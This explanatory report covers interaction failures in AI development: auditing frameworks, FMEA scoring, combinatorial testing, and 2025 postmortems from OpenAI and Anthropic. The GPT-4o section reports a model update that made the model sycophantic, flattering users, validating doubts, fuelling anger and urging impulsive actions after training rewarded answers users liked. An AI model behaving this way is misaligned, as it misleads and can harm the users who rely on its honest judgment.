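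Variation between versions of a model can matter more when the average looks acceptable. The same researchers made 100 versions of a language model that rated how similar two sentences were. Every version's ratings agreed closely with people's, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The versions differed much more in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women, and the correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In another experiment, the performance of ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

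In all these cases, the data and the training code could meet their specifications and the model could pass its test. In the last example, a test with the new camera would make the problem a component failure, but developers would have to know beforehand to write that test. The finding also limits how long an audit result stays valid. A company that retrains a model can get one that has the same headline score but behaves differently, so it would need to repeat the extra tests each time.

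These networks are small by 2026 standards, so the spreads may differ in size in current models. Yoon and Kim report a loosely similar modern result, in which the same correction harmed two of their three agents. But those agents ran on three different companies' models, whereas D'Amour's image classifiers all came from the same pipeline.

### Where work fell between teams

By 2022, researchers had begun to study the people on each side of these interfaces. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies. About half worked mainly on machine learning, and the rest included software engineers, managers and operations staff. The interviewers asked how data scientists, who build models, work with the software engineers who build the product around those models.

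Thirteen organisations built a model first and a product around it later. Their data scientists often received data and a request for high accuracy, with little idea of what the product was for. Another thirteen started from a product, but their product teams sometimes made promises without consulting the model's builders. One project manager wanted to claim that a system would have no false positives. The remaining two organisations built the model and product together and reported fewer problems, although two cases are weak evidence. Few model teams received any requirements beyond accuracy and data security, so there could easily be no one responsible for speed, memory use or fairness.

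Training data caused the most friction. The team that built the model was usually not the team that collected or understood the data, and existing documentation was almost never enough. One participant described a shared database with thousands of columns where other teams "just dump features". Data sources changed without notice, and model teams often had too little influence to demand otherwise. Hiring a data supplier gave them more control, but specifications could still be ambiguous. When one team gave several labelling companies the same unclear specification, their labels differed widely.

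Many model teams considered their work finished once they had delivered an accurate model. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole product either, or tested it only occasionally. An auditor applying Leveson's theory would look for this enforcement gap. In one company, the two teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late in the project. Data scientists also used "performance" to mean accuracy, while many engineers took it to mean speed. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their product behaved in use.

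Nahar and colleagues interviewed few managers and no clients or dedicated data specialists, and at several organisations they interviewed only one person. Ten participants commented on a draft and broadly agreed with it. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes similar misunderstandings at IBM, but is based on interviews with four people, all on the AI side.

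Many developers now build on a model from another organisation and may never meet the people who trained it. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 recorded incidents. The developers generally knew what could go wrong. Their weakest work was in the early stages of preparing a project and choosing a model, where poor documentation was one of the obstacles. This suggests that warning developers about risks will not be enough if they cannot find out what they are building on.

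### Documentation, schema checks and lineage

Three kinds of check emerged in this period, each covering a different part of the problem. One is data documentation, which describes where a dataset came from, how and when people collected it, what each column means and what is missing. A major strength is that it can record meaning, such as which end of a scale is harmful. It can also rescue data later. Sambasivan and colleagues describe how a team collecting data in a Nordic ocean recorded even the time of a lunch break in its field notes, which later helped the team explain an anomaly and keep a large part of the dataset.

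But documentation contains only what its writer thought to record, and it helps only the people who read it. It can also go out of date when the data changes. An auditor can test the documentation by asking someone on the receiving team to explain a few columns and comparing the answers with what is written.

A schema lists the columns that one team promises another, with the type of value and permitted range for each. A schema check is a program that compares every delivery with this list and raises an alarm if, say, a column is missing or contains text instead of numbers. These checks catch a common fault. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) notes that the owners of a data source frequently rename, drop or change the type of columns without warning the teams that rely on them.

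A schema check cannot detect a misunderstanding about a value that has the right form. The harm score would have passed because it was a number between 0 and 1, as promised. Some teams add a distribution check, which compares the typical values in each batch of data with earlier ones. If the data team had reversed its scale, the average score would have jumped from about 0.07 to about 0.93 and set off the alarm. But the training team had misread the scale from the start, so there was no change to detect. In the delivery example, a distribution check might detect that estimate A had dropped by 8 minutes on rainy days, but someone would still have to realise that this improvement was bad for the combined model.

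Lineage is the record of which data, code and earlier models went into a given model. Sculley and colleagues describe an early tool at Google that let engineers label each data source and input. Automated checks then confirmed that everything had a label and traced every dependency back to its origin. Engineers can use such a record to trace a bad prediction back to its possible causes, or to find which models a planned change might affect. Eshun and colleagues consider lineage central to diagnosis because the symptom usually appears several steps after the cause.

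Lineage shows that two components are connected, but not whether the people responsible for them agree about what passes between them. In the harm-score case, it would have led an investigator from the training data to the classifier, but not to the misreading. It also misses undeclared consumers, who read a log file without registering, unless the company restricts access. A thorough record would include the random seed, which helps engineers reproduce a particular model, but they still have to test that model to learn how it behaves on a new camera.

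Tools for all this are now widely available, but Eshun and colleagues compared eight commercial monitoring products and found that none covered data, machine learning and software delivery together, so teams often need two or three. They relied on the vendors' own descriptions and were proposing an alternative design, which they did not test. If they are right about the gaps, an auditor should ask which tool, if any, monitors the handoffs between these areas.

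## The first audits of the AI development process, 2020 to 2024

Documentation, schema checks and lineage records mainly help the engineers who build a system. The best-known AI auditors before 2020 worked outside the companies and saw only what finished products did. One such audit found that face-analysis systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Findings like this raised public awareness, but they came after the products were in use, and outputs alone rarely showed which development decision had caused the problem.

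In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that companies also audit themselves, before launch and throughout development. Their framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an invented consulting firm that has two clients. One wants photo booths that take the picture when a customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

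### From the first plans to the final report

In scoping, the auditors find out what the product is for and whom it might hurt. They ask the product team for its requirements document and the ethical principles it has agreed to follow, and they look at similar products elsewhere. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. For the photo booth, the worst harm they foresee is annoying or excluding a customer, whereas a bad screening tool could split up a family or leave a child in danger.

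Auditors use mapping to establish who built what. They list the people involved, draw a diagram of the development process and write an overview of the engineering, which is especially useful when several models feed one product. They also read the records of earlier versions and interview people close to the work. Raji and colleagues justify the interviews by citing Leveson's point that a decision, such as the choice of a dataset, can be correct in the limited context where someone made it and still cause trouble when combined with other people's decisions. Such interviews could have exposed the misread harm score.

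In artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that development should have produced and tick them off on a checklist. Two particularly important documents are the datasheet, which documents a dataset, and the model card, which gives a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it, or they write it themselves. For the smile detector, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the training images are of people aged 45 or under.

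Testing is the only stage in which the auditors spend much time with the system itself. They try inputs chosen to provoke the failures they consider most important, such as faces that might confuse the smile detector, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on repairs with the engineers. The records go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical devices, which the auditors condense into a report. In the invented cases, the firm could go ahead with the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and adding a consent screen, but might cancel the screening tool.

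Auditing a smile detector this way takes a lot of paperwork, and Raji and colleagues admit that auditing is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They argue for following the whole process partly because it helps auditors find the causes of failures. If a test shows that a model fails on older faces, auditors can use the datasheet to look for a likely cause and decide what to change. Following the process also helps them examine decisions that never appear as failures. For example, developers of a child-protection tool must make a value judgment about whether to risk more false alarms or more missed cases, and an accuracy figure doesn't show what they chose. A fixed procedure also helps auditors get their findings accepted, as surveys of tax audits have found.

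Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, so an audit can turn into reputation management. Their examples are hypothetical, so the paper explains how such an audit would work but doesn't show that it finds problems other methods miss.

### How an FMEA ranks failures

The auditors use a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide what to test. They start it during mapping and update it after the tests. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces the method to a United States military procedure of 1949. NASA and the car industry adopted it later, and hospitals now use it.

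Improvement Cymru's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, a guide from the Welsh health service, describes the usual procedure. A team lists the steps of a process as people actually carry them out. For each step, it asks what could go wrong, why, and with what result. It then scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

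The data team in the harm-score example might write this row, with scores chosen for illustration.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | The classifier scores each document for harm |
| Failure | Harmful documents written in slang get a low score |
| Cause | The classifier learned from too few examples of slang |
| Effect | Harmful text enters the training data |
| Severity | 8 |
| Likelihood | 4 |
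| Difficulty of detection | 3, because the team compares scores with human judgments |
| Risk priority number | 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 |

If the team added slang to the classifier's examples and lowered the likelihood to 2, the number would fall to 48.

The detection score is easy to get backwards, because a high number means people would probably not notice the failure. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) and *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) both describe a scale on which a high number means detection is likely, but still multiply it by the other two scores. This moves a failure that nobody would notice toward the bottom of the list. Two teams that filled in one table using opposite scales would repeat the harm-score mistake in their own safety analysis.

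The numbers are also less precise than they look. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a likelihood scale from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. The highest rate is more than 500 times the lowest, but on a scale of 1 to 10 its score is only ten times as high. The scores are also subjective, because reliable data on failures is often missing. Multiplying them can rank a frequent nuisance (3 × 6 × 6 = 108) above a rare catastrophe (10 × 2 × 2 = 40). An auditor reading an FMEA should therefore check every high-severity row, whatever its product.

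### When no part has failed

A more serious problem for finding interaction failures is that FMEA starts from the failure of a part. In the harm-score case, both components worked as intended, so a detailed list of each one's possible failures could leave out the actual danger. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* concludes that FMEA suits bottom-up analysis and cannot detect complex system-level ethical failures. Sulaman and colleagues add that it considers only one cause of an effect at a time, which also excludes accidents like Three Mile Island, where several small failures combined.

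Defenders of FMEA can answer that a team could list the handoff as a separate step. The failure would then be that the training team mistakes a high harm score for a sign of high quality. A team might give it a severity of 9, a likelihood of 3 and a detection score of 9, because nobody checks the sampled documents. The product is 243, which would rank this failure well above the slang problem. According to ReliaSoft's *Key Factors for Effective FMEAs*, leaving out interfaces is a common mistake, and at least half of the problems that appear in use occur at interfaces or in integration. ReliaSoft is a vendor and gives no source for that figure.

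Mayoral and Smith (2009), in *Extending FMECA to System of Systems (SoS) Interfaces*, worked out a version of the method for cases in which neither of two connected systems "has failed by its own definition". They take each pair of output and input in turn and multiply three probabilities:

- that the first system's output falls outside what the second can accept
- that the second system then stops working
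- that this loss ruins the whole mission

Suppose a signal averages 10 volts with a standard deviation of 1 volt, and the receiving system accepts up to 12. If the variation follows a normal curve, the signal exceeds the limit about 2.3% of the time. If half of those cases disable the receiver, and one disabled receiver in five ruins the mission, the chance of the signal ruining the mission is 0.023 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.2%. Engineers could compare that figure with those for other interfaces and work on the riskiest first.

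This was a proposal, and Mayoral and Smith still needed real failure rates to validate it. It also suits failures in a signal better than failures in how the signal is interpreted. Their plan for a first trial covered cables and wireless links but left out the network layers where applications interpret data. A misread harm score is never out of range, so measuring the signal would not reveal how likely the misreading is.

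Some evidence suggests that an FMEA can do as well as a method designed around interactions. Sulaman and colleagues applied it to a car's collision-avoidance system, counting interface errors among the possible causes, and got results similar to those from their earlier analysis of the same system using STPA. But this was one system with a known design, and the lead researcher had already studied its hazards for the first analysis, which may have made them easier to find the second time.

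The method does allow a row for an interface, as the defence claims, but whether an interface gets one depends on who takes part and where they draw the boundary. Improvement Cymru advises including everyone involved in the process, which would bring the data and training teams together, but the team wouldn't know to invite undeclared consumers. Improvement Cymru also advises teams with a large, complex process to analyse only part of it, which can leave out a handoff at the edge of that part.

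### What the audits of these years examined

Davis and colleagues published the best review of this period in August 2026. Most of the 58 documents it covers, the oldest from 2019, proposed a method instead of applying one. The search ended in November 2024, so the review does not include the incidents and audits of the next two years.

Davis and colleagues sorted the audits by where the parts meet, and found three kinds of site. Their examples all come from hospitals.

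| Site | What meets there | Example of a question for the audit | Who often takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-component | Parts of one AI system | Do patient records pick up formatting errors on the way to a diagnostic model, and change its answers? | Developers |
| System-environment | One AI system and the people and institutions around it | How do doctors use the system's recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first? | Subject experts and users |
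| Multi-system | Two or more AI systems | What happens when a commercial language model summarises patient records and a second system uses the summaries to predict risk? | Managers and policymakers |

The harm-score failure belongs at an inter-component site, where faults are easiest to trace because data flows into a model and the model produces outputs in a fixed order. Effects between a system and its surroundings tend to run in loops, as when doctors come to rely on a tool and stop checking it. Multi-system sites were the hardest to audit because the documents usually covered the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and suppliers and customers rarely worked together to trace a problem between the two.

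The documents named 33 different qualities for auditors to assess. Technical performance was the most common, at 69%. Only three qualities were specific to integration, and few documents assessed any of them:

- **Compatibility** (10.3%, or six documents) means that the connections between parts work, for example that software versions match.
- **Completeness** (8.6%, or five documents) means that nothing necessary is missing. A heart-disease model that uses country of origin, for instance, needs data that covers all the relevant countries.
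- **Oversight** (6.9%, or four documents) means that someone clearly has the authority to make a decision and uses it. One audit looked at whether social workers kept or changed their own risk scores after seeing an algorithm's.

Even these might not catch a misread score, because the two teams' software was technically compatible and no data was missing. An oversight check might help if it covered who had the authority to define the score.

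Most of this work was closer to evaluation than to audit by the standards of aerospace. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor" for anyone involved, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In 65.5% of them, several kinds of people shared the auditing, which brings in more knowledge but can leave nobody responsible for the result. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases and only in English, so they may have missed work done inside companies and by community groups.

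### Missing tools and unreadable data

Auditors in these years described more practical obstacles. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms and universities. They also classified 390 tools that auditors use or could use.

About half of the tools helped auditors set standards, through statements of principle, checklists and documentation templates. Another 30% or so measured a model's performance, fairness or explainability. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and two helped them communicate results. Ojewale and colleagues found none for managing or cleaning the data auditors collect, although several practitioners wanted one.

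One government auditor said 90% of the work was "figuring out what different tables are, and what different columns are". Like the training team with its column headed "score", the auditors had the data but not what its makers knew about it. They had to ask for more documents or work out what the data meant by hand.

Many auditors could not get the data at all. A practitioner at a non-profit said that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. Others worried that the companies controlled what they saw, or that collecting data without permission could bring a lawsuit or criminal charges. One journalist preferred to stay outside, arguing that inside access can be a trap and that outputs are what affect people. That is reasonable for investigating harm to the public, but an auditor without inside access has little chance of finding which handoff went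 wrong.

The survey covers mainly publicly listed, English-language tools from Western organisations, so a large company may have had better ones internally.

### Why auditors mostly measured models

Davis and colleagues cite a count of available responsible AI measures in which over 57% target the model and 3% target the full system. Some auditors also treated the model and the full system as the same thing. One study in the review set out to audit AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model, using metrics such as the share of actual melanoma cases it caught.

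Lack of access is a good explanation for why outside auditors focused on performance. But nearly three quarters of the audits in the review took an internal approach, and performance was still what they assessed most often, so insiders must have had other reasons.

A model is much easier to test than a handoff. An auditor can run a model on a set of examples, get a score and compare it with last month's. To test a handoff, the auditor first has to find out that it exists, and companies often had no description of the whole system. In mid-2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed ethical and social risks at six companies. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people "to write down a model of the entire system".

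A product manager in the same study did not know whether the research team or the product managers were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative. Some ethics reviews were optional, and some interviewees said that product teams resisted work that might delay a launch. Interviewees liked the structure of FMEA, but one thought that engineering culture was so far from such methods that companies would need to hire a new type of person. These were first reactions in interviews of about an hour, and none of the interviewees tried the method on a real product as part of the study.

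Hospitals had a better reason to concentrate on the model. A hospital that buys a system usually cannot change how the developer built it, but it can learn when the system fails and restrict its use. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted the five-stage audit of Raji and colleagues for doctors as well as developers, and focused it on finding a model's errors. The paper kept the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) as a way to guide thinking, but warned that its results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

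Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues carried out such an audit on a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The model had done very well in earlier validation, but it made troubling errors on patients with unusual anatomy, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) adds that the model's sensitivity, the share of real fractures it catches, fell at the cut-off score its developers had set in advance. A hospital that relied on the earlier results would have missed more fractures than it expected.

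This audit found a danger by measuring a model. Its result could also point to a problem at the interface between the developers and the hospital, since a cut-off chosen on one set of patients may not suit another. To confirm that, an auditor would need to know how the developers chose the cut-off and what they told the hospital about it. Some companies may have asked such questions internally, but they rarely publish their audits, so the literature from these years contains few examples.

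## Company postmortems of 2025: changes that passed alone and failed together

Companies rarely publish internal audits, but after users notice an incident, some publish a postmortem, a written account of what happened and why. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published one about a failure that several changes had contributed to. The companies chose what to include, but the postmortems still contain details of training and engineering that outsiders could not have learned from the models' outputs.

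### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

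The update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

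OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its signals, so this example of how the failure can happen uses invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. A thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9, and the company adds it with a weight of 0.3. Another team proposes a warmth signal that happens to give the same scores as the thumbs signal and gets the same weight.

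| Signals used in training | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Primary and warmth | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| All three | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The honest reply still has the higher total score when either new signal is added alone, so each team could test its own change and find no harm. When both are added, the flattering reply scores higher.

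OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the new version. Staff experienced in designing model behaviour also talked to the model at length, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off.

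None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The metrics were good but a few testers were uneasy, and OpenAI decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

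The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees. Four employees also said people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version each day.

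The A/B test was a poor check on this change because the new reward signal trained the model to give answers that users liked, and the test measured whether users liked them. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. An auditor reviewing a launch should therefore ask which tests measure something that training did not reward.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version dated from late March and was also among those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic, but OpenAI wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding.

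OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on indirect or qualitative evidence alone, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase with volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

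The evidence that these changes were harmless alone and became harmful together is incomplete, though people often describe the case that way. OpenAI offered that explanation as an early assessment, saying that each change "may have played a part", and did not publish sycophancy rates for the separate changes. Because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, each change looking beneficial alone is weak evidence that none of them was sycophantic alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams found that training had put too much weight on chats that users liked. If that was enough to cause the problem, this was a component failure that a sycophancy test of that one change would have caught. The March version was also sycophantic, which suggests that some of the problem existed before the April changes.

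### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's incident happened in the systems that deliver a finished model to users. In August and early September 2025, some people got noticeably worse answers from Claude, which the company traced to three bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so engineers have to check any infrastructure change on every platform and configuration.

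| Bug | Start | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | The system sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A faulty setting on Google chips sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Token-selection bug | 26 August | The program that picks the next token on Google chips sometimes left out the most probable one | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

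The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent more ordinary requests to the long-input servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4's requests went to the wrong servers. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

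The load-balancing change would presumably have done no harm if the router had been working correctly, and an engineer reviewing it alone would have had little reason to object. The change is also an example of configuration drift, since it made earlier measurements of the routing error out of date.

The token-selection bug's history went back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token even though they had set the model to always choose it. They added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, which meant that different parts of the calculation could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

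But the workaround had also been hiding a worse bug. The program used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results. So a correct repair to one part made the whole system worse, as in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues had described ten years earlier. The bug also came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

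Interactions were only partly to blame. An engineer could have tested the router by sending it a short request and checking where it went, and the approximate method by comparing its results with exact ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check a single piece of code. His criticism is fair, although a unit test would have found the approximation error only if it used one of the affected batch sizes. As with the Mars orbiter, the interactions mainly explain how a small fault became a large one and why people took so long to find it.

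### Why diagnosis took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. At first the complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. After two more bugs were introduced, users on different platforms reported different symptoms at different rates, and many users saw no problem. Engineers could not find a single cause that fit the reports. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with a standard load-balancing change made the same day.

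Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, for example, that a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the average falls by 0.008 × 40, or about 0.3 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the fall. If 16% went astray, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which would be easy to see, but only in a test run on the live service at that hour. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would show no fall.

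Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the cases they needed to reproduce the bugs. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by sending scripted conversations through the live service, since these contain no one's private messages. Anthropic similarly promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

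### Measuring whether two changes interact

To find out whether two changes interact, a developer can build four versions of the system: one without either change, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. If y is the measured rate of some bad behaviour, the interaction effect is

y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(0)

Here y(0) is the rate with neither change. The formula compares the rate with both changes to the rate expected if their separate effects simply added up.

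Suppose a developer measures how often a model gives sycophantic answers:

| Version | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 10% |
| A only | 11% |
| B only | 12% |
| Both | 25% |

From a baseline of 10%, change A alone adds 1 point and change B alone adds 2, so the developer would expect 13% with both. The actual rate is 25%, so the interaction effect is 25 − 11 − 12 + 10 = 12 points. Two reviewers who each looked at one change could reasonably have approved a rise of 1 or 2 points.

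With 100 graded answers per version, chance would typically move the interaction estimate by about 7 points, so an estimate of 12 points would not be convincing. With 400 answers per version, chance would typically move it by about 3.5 points. The random seed adds more variation, as D'Amour and colleagues found, so a careful developer would train each version more than once if it could.

The same formula applies to Anthropic's figures for misrouted requests. The misrouting rate should have been zero with neither the routing error nor the load-balancing change, and presumably also zero with only the load-balancing change. It was 0.8% with only the routing error and reached 16% with both. The interaction was therefore about 15 percentage points, though it would be somewhat smaller in a more typical hour.

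For OpenAI, the most important of the four versions was the one with both changes, because that was the one it meant to launch. The company built and tested that version but did not measure sycophancy. Testing every version with the same evaluations would still have missed the problem. Once someone is measuring the right behaviour, comparing the other versions shows which change to remove and whether removing one would be enough.

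### Testing fewer combinations

Three changes, each either included or left out, can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions: none, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Ten changes can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Statisticians call a test of every version a full factorial design. A developer might manage this for ten edits to a system prompt, since each version needs only new text and another round of testing. Ten changes to post-training would require 1,024 training runs. Merging may be an exception, since a developer with five separately trained copies, like the K2 Team, could build all 32 combinations with little extra computation, and most of the work would be testing them.

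A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations of changes. For three changes, A, B and C, a developer could build only four of the eight possible versions: none, AB, AC and BC. To estimate the effect of C, the developer would compare the average result of the two versions that include C with the average of the two that do not.

This saves half the work, but it can mislead. If the rates are the same as in the earlier example and C has no effect, the four versions give 10% (none), 25% (AB), 11% (AC) and 12% (BC). The versions with C average 11.5%, and those without it average 17.5%. The developer would conclude that C lowers sycophancy by 6 points, but that difference comes from the interaction between A and B. Designs with more versions can avoid this confusion. For ten changes, a standard design with 128 versions can separately estimate the effect of each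 change and the interaction between each pair, as long as interactions among three or more changes are too small to matter.

Pairwise testing requires only that the tested versions include all four combinations for every pair of changes: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. Six versions are enough for ten changes.

| Version | Changes included |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
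| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

The developer should add a seventh version with all ten changes, because that is the one it intends to launch. Suppose only versions 2 and 3 of the original six were sycophantic. If two changes acting together caused this, they must both be among changes 1, 2 and 3. Testing three more versions, one for each possible pair, could identify the pair responsible. The method is good at detecting a bad pair, but it does not measure the size of the interaction. It can also miss a bad pair if another change in the same version cancels the harm.

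Developers can also start from the full version and remove one change at a time, which machine learning researchers call ablation. For ten changes this takes twelve versions, including the full version and the one with no changes. In the two-change example, removing A lowers the rate by 13 points, from 25% to 12%, and removing B lowers it by 14, to 11%. These falls add up to 27 points, but the two changes together raised the rate by only 15, which shows that they interact. Ablation can fail when two changes each cause the same harm, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing each change alone would catch that case.

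### How many conditions a fault needs

Pairwise testing is a sensible way to save effort if most faults need only one or two conditions to appear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this in ordinary software between 1999 and 2004. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a typical fault from the NIST data, which occurred in a medical device when the altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute, though neither condition caused it alone.

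*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) combined several such studies. Of 342 software cases in 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those 109 faults, and the most complicated needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of recorded failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. The paper added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, where no failure needed more than a handful of conditions.

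These numbers make thorough testing look practical. A program with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ possible combinations. One tool could cover every pair of values in 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six, and reports that in several studies this found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

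Pairwise testing did less well on some systems. In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, it found over 80% of two types of planning fault but only about half of the engine and interface faults. LogiGear Magazine reports that pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults in earlier investigations. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive", and the counts may also be too optimistic, because they include only faults that somebody found and described well. A fault that needs eight conditions is less likely to occur than one that needs fewer, and less likely to be understood when it does.

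The findings probably apply fairly well to the software around a model. The approximation bug at Anthropic needed three conditions, which is within NIST's range: a particular range of batch sizes, certain model configurations and the absence of the old workaround. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and long conversations and agents' tasks are such sequences.

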